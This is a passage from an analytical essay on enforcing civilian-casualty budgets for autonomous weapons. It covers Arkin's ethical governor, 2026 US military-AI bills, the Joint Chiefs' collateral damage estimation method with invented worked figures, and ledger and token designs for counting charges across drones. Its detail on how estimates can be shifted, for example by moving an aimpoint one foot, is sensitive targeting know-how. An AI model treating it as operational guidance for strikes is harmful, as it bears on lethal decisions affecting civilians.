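It then tests those statements against a stored set of constraints, which people write before the mission based on the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Some are prohibitions, such as a ban on damaging a protected cultural site. Others are obligations, orders to engage a certain kind of target. The governor lets the attack continue only if it violates no prohibition and at least one obligation applies, so a robot without orders to fire does not fire, even at a lawful target.

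The governor then assesses proportionality. It receives the target's level of military necessity as an input and does not work out for itself what destroying the target would contribute to the war. It searches through the available weapons, aiming patterns and release positions, and for each combination it estimates the chance of neutralizing the target and the damage to civilians and their property. It looks for the least harmful combination that is effective enough, and checks that the harm is acceptable for a target with that level of necessity.

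Suppose that a target requires at least a 70 percent chance of success and that its level of necessity tolerates 3 civilian casualties. A large bomb offers 95 percent with an estimate of 8, a small missile offers 80 percent with an estimate of 2, and a gun offers 30 percent with an estimate of 0. The governor rejects the bomb for its harm and the gun for its weakness, and selects the missile. If the level of necessity tolerated only 1 casualty, no option would remain, and the governor would withhold permission to fire. (The numbers are invented, but the order of the steps follows the design.)

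Arkin's team tested a prototype on a simulated unmanned aircraft. One scenario drew on a 2006 incident in Afghanistan, when a US drone filmed a large group of Taliban fighters at a funeral and US forces held back because the fighters were in a cemetery. The governor blocked the attack in the simulation. The tests showed that software could apply encoded rules consistently, block a forbidden attack and choose a less harmful weapon. Because the designers supplied the identifications, damage estimates and levels of necessity, the tests did not show that a robot could recognize a cemetery or a fighter from its own sensors, that the estimates would match real damage, or that the levels were right.

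In *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012), the roboticist Noel Sharkey identified the main weakness by separating two proportionality problems. The "easy" problem is to choose the weapon and aim that do the least harm, and the "hard" one is to decide whether the military advantage justifies any such harm at all. The governor's search addresses the easy problem, but the level of necessity and the damage allowed at that level already assume an answer to the hard one. Human Rights Watch made a related criticism in *Losing Humanity* (2012), arguing that proportionality depends on what a reasonable commander would decide in circumstances that no programmer can list in advance.

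Arkin has long argued that robots need not be perfect, only better than human soldiers, who sometimes kill out of fear or anger. This is a fair standard for the prohibitions, since a machine that never fires on a cemetery may well do better than a frightened soldier. It is harder to apply to proportionality. Current AI could read the intelligence reports on a target and write a far better assessment of its military value than any system available in 2009. But showing that the assessment was better than a commander's would require correct answers to compare it with, and the experts in Statman's study could not agree on them.

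The governor takes account of military necessity and considers each attack separately, as the law does, but it keeps no running total of casualties, so earlier casualties don't affect whether it approves another strike. The casualty budget keeps that total but doesn't account for military necessity. A designer could combine the two by applying the governor's test to each strike and a budget to all of them together, but the hard part, judging proportionality, would still depend on settings that people had entered beforehand.

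### The 2026 bills in Congress

Members of the US Congress proposed several laws on military AI in 2026, but none appears to put a numerical limit on civilian casualties into software. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares six Senate bills and finds that nearly all of them treat human judgment as the main safeguard. It also finds that none systematically requires an assessment of the harm military AI systems may cause civilians, or deals with the pace of AI-assisted campaigns, the problem a casualty budget is meant to address.

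The bills do touch on civilian harm in other ways:

| Proposal | Main provisions that bear on civilian harm |
|---|---|
| Schiff (Senate) | Tests with realistic civilian presence; reports to Congress on incidents with civilian casualties |
| Gillibrand (Senate) | Ban on most autonomous weapons; a legal opinion on proportionality before Congress may approve an exception |
| Slotkin (Senate) | Waiver for lethal autonomy only if the error rate is no higher than that of human operators |
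| Kelly (Senate) | A permanent civilian harm office in the Pentagon; records of targeting decisions |
| Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs (House) | Targets checked against a source that is not purely AI-generated, for five years |

Elissa Slotkin's bill comes closest to a numerical limit, but it compares error rates and does not address how many people may die when the system makes no error. The House bill, the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*, was introduced in July (Axios, *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*, 2026) and has no provision specifically on civilian harm. It would have the Pentagon report how far the new procedures have prevented or delayed the use of force, but not how many civilians were harmed.

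Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would allow a few kinds of autonomous weapon, mostly defensive, and only within set limits of time, area, environment and operation. A system that could not finish an engagement within those limits would have to stop or ask an operator. For any other autonomous weapon, the Pentagon would need a joint resolution of Congress, which would expire after three years. Its request would have to include the opinion of the department's top lawyer on how the system would satisfy proportionality. A person would therefore judge proportionality once for a whole weapon system, which is even further from the individual attack than setting a limit for each class of target.

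A casualty budget would fit most easily into Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*. The bill would require systems to complete engagements within a designated time, area and set of targets, "as well as other relevant constraints", and to stop if they could not. A system could not widen its own limits. A commander would have to review any action likely to cause an "unintended engagement", which includes collateral damage beyond what the law, the rules of engagement or the commander's intent allows. A commander could express that intent as a number, although the bill does not require one. But the bill would also bar an unmanned weapon that has lost communications from selecting and attacking targets that no authorized person had already chosen. That would rule out the kind of mission where a budget enforced on board would matter most, because the system could not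 contact a human for a decision.

The defense policy bill is the most likely way for any of this to become law. The Senate committee's draft of June 10 largely follows a proposal by Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. It would sort military AI systems into two tiers by how much human judgment they need to reduce risks to troops and civilians, require reviewers to consider the risk to "nontargets", and set up a repository of failures. An attempt to open debate in the full Senate fell short on July 14, with 50 senators in favor and 46 against, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its own version, but Cooper and Burke (2026) still had only the Senate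 committee's text to compare it with in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

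## How the US method turns a planned strike into a casualty estimate

A casualty budget would need a casualty estimate for every strike, and the US military already has a standard method for producing one. The public text of the method is version B of the Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction on no-strike lists and collateral damage, issued in December 2015. The original version, from February 2009, combined an older manual on estimating damage and casualties with a separate policy on places that forces must not strike.

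Version B no longer applies. Version C dropped the cutoff value, and version D replaced version C in May 2021. But most of the method has probably survived, since the military still teaches casualty estimation.

The method consists of five questions. Has someone positively identified the target? Are there civilians or protected objects within reach of the weapon? Could another weapon, or the same one used differently, spare them and still accomplish the mission? If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause? Is that harm excessive for the advantage expected, and must a higher commander decide? Most of the work is in finding a less harmful weapon or tactic. An analyst who finds one usually doesn't estimate the number of casualties.

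### Circles around the target

The main tool is a circle on an aerial image. Its radius, the collateral effects radius, is the distance beyond which the risk to civilians falls below a set threshold. The radius allows for the reach of the warhead and for the chance that the weapon lands off target. That chance has two sources, the inaccuracy of the weapon and the inaccuracy of the target's coordinates, which the method combines as

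$$T = \sqrt{W^2 + L^2}.$$

Here $W$ is the distance from the aimpoint within which 90 percent of weapons land, and $L$ is the distance from the recorded coordinates within which the target truly lies 90 percent of the time. If $W$ is 18 feet and $L$ is 24 feet, the total error $T$ is 30 feet. (These distances are invented, as are all those that follow. The military keeps the real tables on a classified network.)

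The ground inside the circle is the collateral hazard area. For a large target, the analyst measures the radius from the target's outline, so the area takes the target's shape. If the area contains no civilians or civilian objects, the result is "low" and the analysis can stop. If it does, the result is "high". At levels 1 to 4, this only means that the analyst has to move to the next level, where tighter restrictions on the weapon usually produce a smaller circle.

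If the target is a moving vehicle, the analyst can reverse the procedure and draw the circles around the civilian buildings along its likely route. The result is low if the analyst is reasonably confident that the vehicle will be outside every circle when the weapon detonates.

### Levels 1 to 4

Suppose the enemy uses a small building in a town as a command post. A one-story house stands 30 feet from the planned aimpoint. On the other side, a long two-story apartment block begins 50 feet from the aimpoint and runs directly away from it.

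Level 1 begins with positive identification. The 2009 Joint Staff briefing *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* defines this as "reasonable certainty" that the object of attack is a legitimate military target. The analyst confirms that someone else has made the identification and that the rules of engagement allow the attack. If either condition is not met, the process stops.

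The analyst then draws a circle wide enough to contain the effects of nearly any conventional weapon in the US inventory and searches it for civilian buildings, human shields, and sites such as chemical plants that could poison the surroundings. Every building counts unless it is clearly uninhabitable, like an animal pen. If the only images are more than 90 days old, the analyst must tell the commander about the added risk. This rule partly guards against outdated intelligence like that which officers reportedly used at Minab. If the circle contained none of these buildings, people or sites, the commander could use almost any conventional weapon. Here it contains the house, the block and much of the neighborhood, so the analysis continues.

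At level 2 the analyst considers only precision-guided weapons, and skips this level for unguided bombs and artillery. The analyst can now measure the circle from each aimpoint instead of from the target's outline. The circle is still generous because it has to cover the largest warhead of the chosen type, and the two buildings are still inside it.

Level 3 deals with a particular warhead and fuze. A bomb with a delayed fuze can explode underground or inside the target, where soil or walls absorb most of its fragments. The main danger to people outdoors is then debris thrown up by the explosion, so the circle is usually smaller. If the circle contains an outdoor place where civilians gather, such as a market, the strike will end up at level 5. It goes there directly if the mission requires a guided bomb to explode on the surface, unless the tables make an exception for that weapon. The command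 post has only indoor neighbors and a delayed fuze will work, so the analyst goes on to level 4.

These three levels use the same risk threshold. Outside the circle, a person standing unprotected on open ground in a summer-weight uniform should have less than a 10 percent chance of a serious wound, meaning one that needs treatment at a medical facility.

At Level 4, the analyst assumes that civilians are indoors, and the threshold is for damage to their buildings. The instruction states this threshold in two ways, as less than 1 percent structural damage from blast and as less than a 1 percent probability of such damage. The radius now depends on how well each building resists blast. The analyst may use the nearest building, the weakest one, or a separate radius for each, and this choice can raise or lower the later casualty estimate. The Joint Chiefs concede that nobody has characterized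 the debris that blast creates, although troops have seen it become a significant hazard.

The analyst can also change the direction of attack, move the aimpoint, or take account of a wall that shields a building. Some of these measures reduce one danger but increase another. For example, an artillery shell that bursts in the air is less likely to break into a house but more likely to hit people in the street. Each restriction can also make the attack harder to carry out or more dangerous for the attacking crew. Suppose the best available bomb still has a level 4 radius of 100 feet. The house and part of the apartment block lie within that radius, so the strike goes to level 5.

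Some targets have to go to level 5 whatever the weapon, such as a power station that serves both the army and the town, or a site where the enemy holds civilians as human shields.

A Joint Staff summary table lists "no" for casualties at levels 1 to 4 and "yes" only at level 5. The "no" is reasonable shorthand for a commander considering one strike, but the thresholds allow some risk. If ten people stand just outside a level 3 circle, each could have almost a 10 percent chance of a serious wound. Together they could account for nearly one expected casualty, and the strike would still be rated low. The method produces no casualty estimate for such a strike, so a budget that relied on level 5 would deduct nothing for it, even if it were repeated a thousand times. A token would need an explicit rule for strikes whose assessment ends below level 5.

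### Level 5 and the formula

At level 5 the analyst calculates the casualty estimate $E$:

$$E = \left\lceil \sum_i \frac{A_i}{1{,}000} \times d_i \times f_i \right\rceil$$

For each building or outdoor place $i$, $A_i$ is the affected area in square feet, $d_i$ is the number of people per 1,000 square feet and $f_i$ is the casualty factor. The brackets mean that the analyst rounds only the total up to the next whole number. The total also includes any human shields whom the weapon would endanger, unless they are known to be volunteers, and any casualties that specialist agencies predict from floods or toxic releases.

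The affected area is the building's length times its width times its number of floors times the share of the building inside the circle. The analyst estimates that share by eye, to the nearest 5 percent.

The density comes from a table with more than two dozen kinds of place, from slum housing to museums and stadiums. Each has a value for day, night and special events such as religious holidays. Regional commands are responsible for the values, which reflect local customs and the standard maximum occupancy for each activity. The table in the public text is blank. If the military has better information about a particular building, for instance from watching people come and go, the analyst uses that instead.

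The casualty factor is the share of those people whom the analyst counts as casualties, and it is either 1.0 or 0.25. A building gets 1.0 if any part of it lies within half the circle's radius of the center, and 0.25 if it touches only the outer part of the circle. An outdoor place gets 1.0 anywhere in the circle, because nothing protects the people there. Casualties include the injured as well as the dead, so an estimate of 6 is not a forecast of six deaths.

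In the example, the apartment block has 12,000 square feet of floor space over its two stories. A quarter of it lies between 50 and 100 feet from the aimpoint, which is the outer half of the circle. The house has 1,200 square feet and lies entirely within the circle, partly in the inner half. With invented densities, the worksheet looks like this:

| Building | Affected area (sq ft) | Density, night / day | Casualty factor | Casualties, night / day |
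|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment block | 3,000 | 8 / 4 | 0.25 | 6 / 3 |
| House | 1,200 | 5 / 2.5 | 1.0 | 6 / 3 |
| Total | | | | 12 / 6 |

For example, the day estimate for the block is $3 \times 8 \times 0.25 = 6$. Twice as many people are at home at night, so the night estimate is 12.

With a cutoff of 10, the daytime estimate passes and the night estimate does not. Under version B, the result is "CDE 5 Low" with the restriction "Day attack only". If every estimate had exceeded the cutoff, the result would have been "CDE 5 High", and the strike would have needed approval from the defense secretary or the president unless they had delegated the decision. Level 5 is the only level at which "high" can be the final result.

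If the aimpoint moves one foot toward the apartment block, the block's near end is 49 feet away, just inside the inner half of the circle. The affected share still rounds to a quarter, but the casualty factor rises from 0.25 to 1.0, which raises the block's night estimate from 6 to 24. The total becomes 30 by night and 15 by day, both above the cutoff. The danger to the residents hardly changes, because one foot is far less than the weapon's error.

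A jump like this matters less when a commander can look at the image and see how close the building is to the line. A checker would receive only the number, and it would count 15 casualties against the budget for the daytime strike instead of 6. It would have no way to determine whether the analyst had chosen the aimpoint for a military reason or to keep the block in the outer half. Moving the aimpoint to protect civilians is legitimate, and the Joint Chiefs encourage analysts to consider it before level 5. But moving it one foot can lower the estimate by nine casualties while preventing almost none.

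### Adding up estimates

The analyst completes a separate worksheet for each target. A casualty budget would add the estimates together, which creates some problems that do not arise when a commander compares one estimate with a cutoff.

Rounding each estimate up to a whole number can use up a casualty budget too quickly. Suppose a strike affects 400 square feet of a storage building with a density of 1 person per 1,000 square feet and a casualty factor of 0.25. The calculation gives 0.1 casualties, which the analyst rounds up to 1. Two hundred such strikes would use up a budget of 200 casualties, although the unrounded estimates total only 20. The mission software could avoid this by keeping the fractions, but the amounts it deducts from the budget would then differ from the official estimates.

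The method can also count the same people twice. If the first bomb leaves the command post standing, a second daytime strike with the same weapon and aimpoint would produce another estimate of 6 for the same residents of the house and the apartment block. The density table would give its ordinary values even if the survivors had fled or families from elsewhere were sheltering in the block. An analyst could correct the figure, but only with information obtained between the strikes.

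The estimate also depends on the weapon, fuze, aimpoint and time of day that the analyst assumed. By default the method separates day from night at twilight, so a delay of a few minutes around dusk could double the estimate for the command post from 6 to 12. A checker that received only the number 6 could not detect the change. It would also need the assumed conditions and a way to confirm that the strike still met them.

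### What the method leaves out

The Joint Chiefs state the method's limits openly. These matter most for a casualty budget:

- It assumes that weapons work as designed and that crews deliver them as planned. The radius allows for ordinary inaccuracy but not for a guidance system that fails.
- It ignores passers-by, such as people in cars or on foot, whose presence nobody can predict with reasonable certainty. Analysts must still account for crowds that they can predict, such as those at a soccer game.
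- It ignores secondary explosions, for instance when a bomb sets off an ammunition store or a military fuel tank.
- It does not require an estimate for most direct-fire weapons, which include tank cannon, machine guns, small rockets and aircraft guns of up to 105 mm. With these the danger comes mainly from where the rounds land and not from a large explosion.
- It assumes rolling terrain and soft soil. On flat, open ground, fragments and debris can reach significantly farther than the tables allow.

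The exclusion of direct-fire weapons would leave the largest gap. An autonomous aircraft could fire a 30 mm gun all day without producing an estimate under this method, so the checker would have nothing to deduct from its budget. The law of proportionality would still apply to every burst. Covering such weapons in a budget would require another way to estimate the casualties they cause.

The Joint Chiefs leave secondary explosions out of the estimate because nobody can consistently predict them, even though ammunition depots are ordinary military targets. If the analyst predicts 2 casualties from the bomb and the burning depot then destroys a street, the strike still deducts only 2 from the casualty budget. The Joint Chiefs tell commanders to consider this additional risk, and a commander can reject a strike because of it even when the estimate is low. A checker could account for the risk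 only if someone had written an extra deduction for depots into its rules.

Other parts of the method raise the estimate. The tables assume the least accurate guidance system for each guided warhead, the radii are rounded up, and the densities reflect busy buildings. The Joint Chiefs call the result "conservative", meaning that it should tend to overstate the risk. That is plausible for a house near where an intact bomb lands at a quiet hour, but much less so for a crowded street beside an ammunition depot. Only comparing estimates with the results of real strikes could show which errors are larger overall.

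The instruction also warns analysts and commanders not to treat the numbers as "ground truth", and says nobody should present a level 5 estimate as a precise "casualty count". Analysts have to tell the commander what they assumed and how uncertain the information is. A token system that passed along only the final number would drop those warnings just before software acted on it.

The Joint Chiefs also call estimates "perishable". An estimate that relies on close observation of a building remains valid only while the observation continues and the target stays positively identified. An estimate made on Monday may be useless on Tuesday if a family has moved in, even though the token's signature is still valid.

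When there is little time, a forward observer or an aircrew can make a quicker field estimate. The Joint Chiefs call this a "degraded mode" that can add risk. The estimate is usually spoken and usually omits level 4 analysis. Field estimates are meant for targets like the roughly 4,000 dynamic ones in the Iran campaign, although how US forces assessed those is not public. If a budget accepted both field and formal estimates at face value, the checker would treat an estimate of 6 called over the radio the same as an estimate of 6 from a complete worksheet.

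### French and European versions

French forces use nearly the same procedure. CICDE's *Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014), a manual from the French military's joint doctrine center, describes a five-level method that is "totally interoperable" with the American and NATO ones. The defense staff sets the acceptable risk to civilians for levels 1 to 4 (the examples given are 0.1, 1 and 10 percent). This risk stays the same across those levels, while the restrictions on the weapon increase. At level 5 the risk is no longer constant, and the analyst estimates the damage numerically.

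The French text also calls for a particular effort to estimate harm far from the explosion, such as the consequences of striking a power plant that supplies a hospital. The American formula counts only people inside the circle, so it would miss patients across town who died when the electricity failed.

The European External Action Service's *Avoiding and Minimizing Collateral Damage in EU-led Military Operations Concept* (2016) sets out the European Union's version, which draws on parts of NATO's 2011 method. It has five levels and similar exclusions but no casualty formula or cutoff value. For each level, the operation plan names the lowest commander who may approve an attack. If the expected damage exceeds that commander's authority, the decision moves to the next level of command and possibly to the EU's Political and Security Committee. A country that contributes forces can also stop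 its own aircraft or artillery from taking part at any stage. These rules determine who decides but don't require every country to calculate casualties the same way, so they would not by themselves supply the numbers for a shared budget.

In both the French and the American texts, the estimate is advice. CICDE says it neither authorizes nor prohibits an attack. The Joint Chiefs write that commanders should not use their method as the "sole justification to impede or delay fires on a legal military target". A checker would do exactly that whenever the casualty estimate for a lawful strike exceeded what remained of the budget. The American instruction allows policy limits stricter than the law, so a commander could probably impose a casualty budget through the rules of engagement. But the estimate alone could then stop an attack, which the method's designers deliberately avoided.

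## How a token could carry a budget and keep count

Even if everyone accepted the casualty estimate for each strike, the checker would still need a balance to deduct it from. The token cannot hold that balance, because its signed limit is still 200 after the hundredth strike.

Nobody appears to have published a design for a casualty budget in a signed token. A designer could assemble one from existing parts, most of which come from work on controlling spending, stock levels or access to offices.

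The closest military proposal is an article by Burak Oktenli for the Modern War Institute at West Point. It addresses weapons that lose permission to attack when jamming degrades their sensors, then regain it too easily when the sensor data briefly improves. Oktenli wants to tie each authorization token to the evidence behind it, so that the token lapses if the sensor data, the target track or the software version changes before the attack. These tokens contain no casualty figure. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes turning rules of engagement into clauses that software and hardware enforce. Its worked example loads a mission plan onto a search-and-rescue drone before launch, and the paper leaves lethal weapons to a sequel.

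### What the token would contain

Payment companies face a similar problem with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as shopping on a user's behalf. AP2's *Payment Mandate*, part of a specification for such purchases, lets a user set a range for each payment, a total budget, conditions for repeat use and a list of permitted sellers. With kinds of target in place of sellers, this covers much of what a military token would need:

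| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Serial number and mission | Token 0417, a named operation |
| Holders | The checkers aboard three named drones |
| Area and kinds of target | One province; command posts and missile launchers |
| Period | 30 days from a stated hour |
| Total budget | 200 |
| Cap per strike | 20 |
| Estimator | One named program, version 4.2, with its public key |
| Charging rule | The charge equals the estimate |
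| Keeper of the count | A ledger at the operations center |
| Top-ups | The issuer, or one named superior |

A token with no budget or no cap could be dangerous if a checker treats the gap as "unlimited". A draft internet standard for payments by AI agents, IETF's *Attested Agent Payment Authorization* (2026), forbids registering a permission with no upper limit and requires an expiry time. It also warns that a permission without an optional restriction is probably broader than its author intended. A checker should therefore reject a token that lacks either a budget or a cap.

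The estimator's version matters because a budget adds up numbers that different software may have produced. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026), whose title refers to the units of text that AI companies bill for, cataloged 63 cases in which AI agents overran their spending limits. Khan's software estimates the cost of each request in advance, and its estimates may be too low if the provider changes how it divides text into billable units mid-session. A casualty estimator would have the same weakness if a regional command revised its table of population densities during a mission, so the version number should cover the tables as well as the program.

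The budget also needs a suitable unit. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, describes a signed token for AI agents that stores its budget in whole cents because its rule language can't handle fractions. A casualty budget could likewise be counted in hundredths of a casualty, so that it wouldn't be exhausted by rounding many small estimates up to a whole casualty each.

The IETF draft lets the party that executes a payment narrow a permission, but only the issuer may widen it, and an agent may never widen its own. A military token could apply the same rule unchanged to increases in its casualty budget. If one officer's signature seemed too little, the token could use the kind of credential described in *Law at the Speed of AI*, which is split into shares and works only after the systems of enough designated officers have each contributed one.

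The token's fields include the ledger because somebody other than the mission software should keep the count. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes giving AI agents a signed budget with six ceilings, including one on irreversible effects and one on cumulative "blast radius", a software term for how far the damage from an action could spread. The infrastructure around the agent keeps the totals, and the agent cannot renegotiate them.

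### One strike through the checker

The example mission has a budget of 200 civilian casualties, a cap of 20 and a balance of 194. The estimate for its next strike is 6.

1. The mission software proposes the strike. It gives the strike a unique number and states the target, aimpoint, weapon, fuze and time.
2. The checker verifies the issuer's signature on the token, and confirms that the token is in force and covers this target, place and time.
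3. The estimator sends a signed estimate of 6. The checker verifies this signature and the estimator's version, and confirms that the estimate assumes the same aimpoint, weapon, fuze and hour as the proposal.
4. The checker applies the charging rule, which gives a charge of 6.
5. It compares the charge with the cap and the balance.
6. It reserves the 6, which leaves a balance of 188, and writes the reservation to permanent storage.
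7. It permits one release, for this strike number only and within a short period. If any earlier step had failed, it would have refused and recorded the reason.
8. When the weapon reports its release, the checker records the charge as final.

The checker must save the reservation before it permits the release. If it permitted the release first and lost power before saving the reservation, it would restart with a balance of 194, which would not account for the missile already in flight. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) applies the same order to AI agents that spend money or change records. The software must store a reservation for the largest possible charge before it sends an external request.

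Subtracting from a budget can go wrong if the software accepts negative numbers. *Concordat* (2026), a programming toolkit for AI agents, lets one agent hand part of its budget to another and subtracts that part from the first agent's allowance. An early version accepted negative amounts, so handing over a negative budget increased the first agent's allowance. A checker with this flaw would raise the balance from 194 to 244 if given an estimate of −50.

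A check may not finish, for example because the estimator doesn't reply. The IETF draft treats this as a failure, and the payment does not go ahead. If a checker allowed strikes whenever it couldn't finish a check, people would have a reason to disrupt its checks.

These steps are quick. Prakash found that verifying a simple signed token took about a twentieth of a millisecond on a laptop processor. Producing the casualty estimate would take far longer than checking it.

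### How a budget of 30 becomes 90

Suppose the issuer signs a token with a budget of 30 and sends a copy to each of three armed drones. If each drone counts only its own strikes, each can use the full 30, and the mission can reach 90 without anyone forging or altering a token.

Prakash acknowledges that the budget in an AIP token is a ceiling for that token, not a running balance. The software that verifies the token doesn't add up past spending, and Prakash leaves that to the surrounding system. In tests, AIP rejected all 600 attempted attacks, which included forged, expired and illegally widened tokens. None of the six kinds of attack was an attempt to spend the same budget twice.

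Drones that share a count can still exceed the budget if two of them read it at the same moment. Say the balance is 8 and drones A and B each propose a strike with a charge of 6. Both read 8, find that 6 is less than 8, and go ahead, for a total charge of 12. Khan tested this situation with AI agents that shared a budget. They overspent in all 30 runs with an unprotected count, but in none with a lock that made each agent finish its check and deduction before the next could begin.

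Khan also wrote a version in which the programming language forbids copying a budget, so a program that copies one will not compile. This protects against a careless programmer, but only inside one program. It can't stop three drones from each carrying a copy of the same file.

### A central ledger

The most direct remedy is to have one party keep the count for everyone. Bowers, Bauer and colleagues worked out how to do this in *Consumable Credentials in Logic-Based Access-Control Systems* (2007), while fitting a building at Carnegie Mellon University with office doors that open by phone. They wanted an employee to be able to let a colleague open a door only once, even though anyone can copy a signed permission.

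Their answer was to name a "ratifier" in the permission. When the colleague wants to open the door, the phone gathers everything else the lock requires, then sends the complete request to the ratifier. If any uses remain, the ratifier records this one and signs its consent. The consent covers only this request, which includes a random number that the lock has just issued, so a copy won't open the door again.

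For a casualty budget, the ratifier would be a ledger at headquarters. The three drones could all carry the same token, since it would permit nothing unless the ledger approved a particular strike.

Bowers and colleagues also required that a request use up all of its permissions or none of them. Their example is a moviegoer who pays for a ticket and then finds the theater full. A strike could have the same problem if it drew on two budgets, say one for the mission and another for the whole city. If the mission's ledger deducted 6 and the city's ledger then rejected the request, the mission would lose 6 from its budget for a strike that never happened. The ratifiers in the Carnegie Mellon system prevent this by following a contract-signing protocol, in which either everyone obtains the fully signed contract or nobody does.

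At the pace of the US campaign in Iran, a ledger would receive only about one request every four minutes. Its weak point is the radio link. A drone that can't reach the ledger has to refuse every strike that would count against the budget, so an enemy could protect itself by jamming the link.

Oktenli discusses the same objection to withdrawing a weapon's permissions when its sensors degrade. Oktenli's answer is to decide before the mission what a weapon may still do in bad conditions, since the enemy will be jamming anyway. The weapon might keep permission to navigate, observe and return, and perhaps to attack a few kinds of target that it can confirm with several of its own sensors. A budget could follow this approach if each drone carried a small allowance that it could use without further approval.

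### A counter on each weapon

A system that carries its allowance onboard must also keep count onboard. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI systems after their release, describes how computer chips could do this. An authority signs a license that contains a budget and a time window, and the chip checks the license and meters its own use without a network connection.

On a drone, the counter should probably sit in a separate tamper-resistant chip. The counter has to keep its value when the power fails, and nobody should be able to restore a used budget by loading an earlier copy of the drone's memory. The chip would lower the balance without authorization but raise it only when it received a signed grant that it had not already used.

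*Resourced Authority* requires a budget in a unit that hardware can measure, such as computing operations, running time or calls to outside tools. Hardware can't measure casualties. A chip on a drone could count weapon releases, but for casualties it would have to subtract whatever number the checker sent. It could show that the subtraction was correct and that nobody had reversed it, but it could not detect that the checker had sent 6 when the number should have been 60.

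Secure counters don't prevent copying either. If the counter on each of the three drones starts at 30, the total is still 90. The issuer has to give each drone its own token, with that drone's name and only part of the budget.

### A budget split in advance

Database engineers solved a closely related problem for companies that keep copies of their data on several continents. *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (Balegas, Serra and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a number that starts at 40 and must never fall below 10. That leaves 30 units to use, and three data centers can receive 10 each. Each center may use its own 10 without contacting the others. Since none can exceed 10, together they can't exceed 30, however long they are out of touch.

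Three drones could share a casualty budget of 30 in the same way. The limit would hold under any amount of jamming, but each drone could use only its own share. If drone A found a target with a charge of 12, its checker would refuse the strike, even though the mission had 30 left and the cap per strike was 20.

The shares also leave remainders. Suppose each drone makes one strike with a charge of 6 and has 4 left. Together the drones have 12 left, enough for two more such strikes, but no single drone has enough for one. If every strike has a charge of $c$ and all the amounts are whole numbers, each of $n$ drones can end up with as much as $c-1$ that it can't use. The unusable total can therefore be as high as $n(c-1)$, or 15 for three drones and a charge of 6.

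The problem gets worse as the number of drones grows. If a budget of 200 is split equally among 50 drones, each gets 4, so none could carry out a strike with a charge of 6. A swarm would need a very large budget, very low estimates or some way to move shares between drones.

Balegas and colleagues let data centers transfer unused units to each other. With transfers, the three drones could use the whole budget:

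| Event | Drone A | Drone B | Drone C |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one strike each | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B gives 2 to A | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| A strikes | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B gives 2 to C | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| C strikes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A drone that gives units to another subtracts them from its own share before the receiver can add them. If the message gets lost, those units are temporarily missing, which is safer than having two drones hold the same units. Each drone also keeps running totals of its own charges and of what it has given away, and these totals never go down. When two drones regain contact, they exchange totals and keep the higher figure for each entry, so a message that arrives late can't overwrite newer totals.

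In tests with a starting value of 6,000, this kind of counter never passed its limit, but the database's ordinary counters did, and they overshot by more as the number of users grew.

Their method for topping up the shares would suit drones less well. A data center that runs low requests half the difference between its share and that of a data center with more, which tends to even them out. That works when each sale is tiny compared with a share. But the drones with 4 units each already have equal shares, so the method would transfer nothing and leave them stuck. They would do better to leave the shares unequal and send units to whichever drone had found a target.

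All of these transfers require contact, and no protocol can remove that requirement. Zhu and Wang prove that if isolated parties are all free to spend the same unallocated unit, they risk overspending. Suppose that A and B lose contact while 6 remains in a common pool. A cannot tell whether B has used the 6. If A may still strike, so may B, and together they can use 12. The issuer therefore has to allocate the 6 before the link fails.

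A practical system would probably combine the three mechanisms. While the links worked, the ledger would hold most of the budget and give each drone a modest share to use when out of contact. A secure counter on the drone would enforce that share. For example, three drones might carry 8 each while the ledger kept 6 in reserve. A drone in contact could then make the strike with a charge of 12 by drawing 4 from the reserve, and one out of contact could make a strike with a charge of 6.

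### Calling off a strike

A strike may be abandoned between the reservation and the release, for example because a child walks into view or the target drives off. The checker should then be able to return the charge to the balance, but it also has to handle other strikes while the charge is reserved.

Patrick O'Neil worked out the accounting in 1986 for businesses whose orders could stay open for a long time. In *The Escrow Transactional Method*, the database sets aside the quantity an order needs and leaves the rest available to other orders. It tracks the lowest and highest values the stock could reach, depending on which open orders go through, and tests each new order against the lowest value.

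Suppose the balance is 30 and the checker reserves 12 for one strike and 15 for another. If both go ahead, 3 will remain, and if neither does, 30 will. The checker refuses a third strike with a charge of 6 because the balance might fall to 3. If the crew then calls off the first strike, the checker returns its 12, the lowest possible balance rises to 15, and the third strike can pass on a second attempt. O'Neil preferred to refuse such requests immediately rather than make them wait, because requests that wait for one another can block each other forever.

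It is harder to tell whether a strike has really been abandoned. Zhu and Wang give the example of an agent that sends a payment request and receives no reply. Its controller assumes the payment failed and returns the money to the budget. Another agent spends that money, and then the first payment goes through.

With weapons, suppose the ledger permits drone A to make a strike with a charge of 6, and then the link drops. Ten minutes later, headquarters assumes that A never fired, restores the 6 and lets drone B use it. When the link returns, A reports that it fired nine minutes before B did. The mission has made two strikes, but the ledger counts only one. A longer wait would not have helped, because a drone that has lost its radio sends no report whether or not it has fired.

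Zhu and Wang therefore keep the charge in place until someone can prove what happened. A refund requires authenticated evidence that the action did not take place and that nobody can still carry it out under the old permission. For a drone, this might be a signed message from its checker confirming that it has canceled the permission and that the missile is still on its rail. If no proof ever arrives, the system can write the amount off, but it can't spend it again. At every moment the categories must satisfy

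$$\text{available} + \text{in transit} + \text{reserved} + \text{uncertain} + \text{spent} + \text{written off} = \text{issued}.$$

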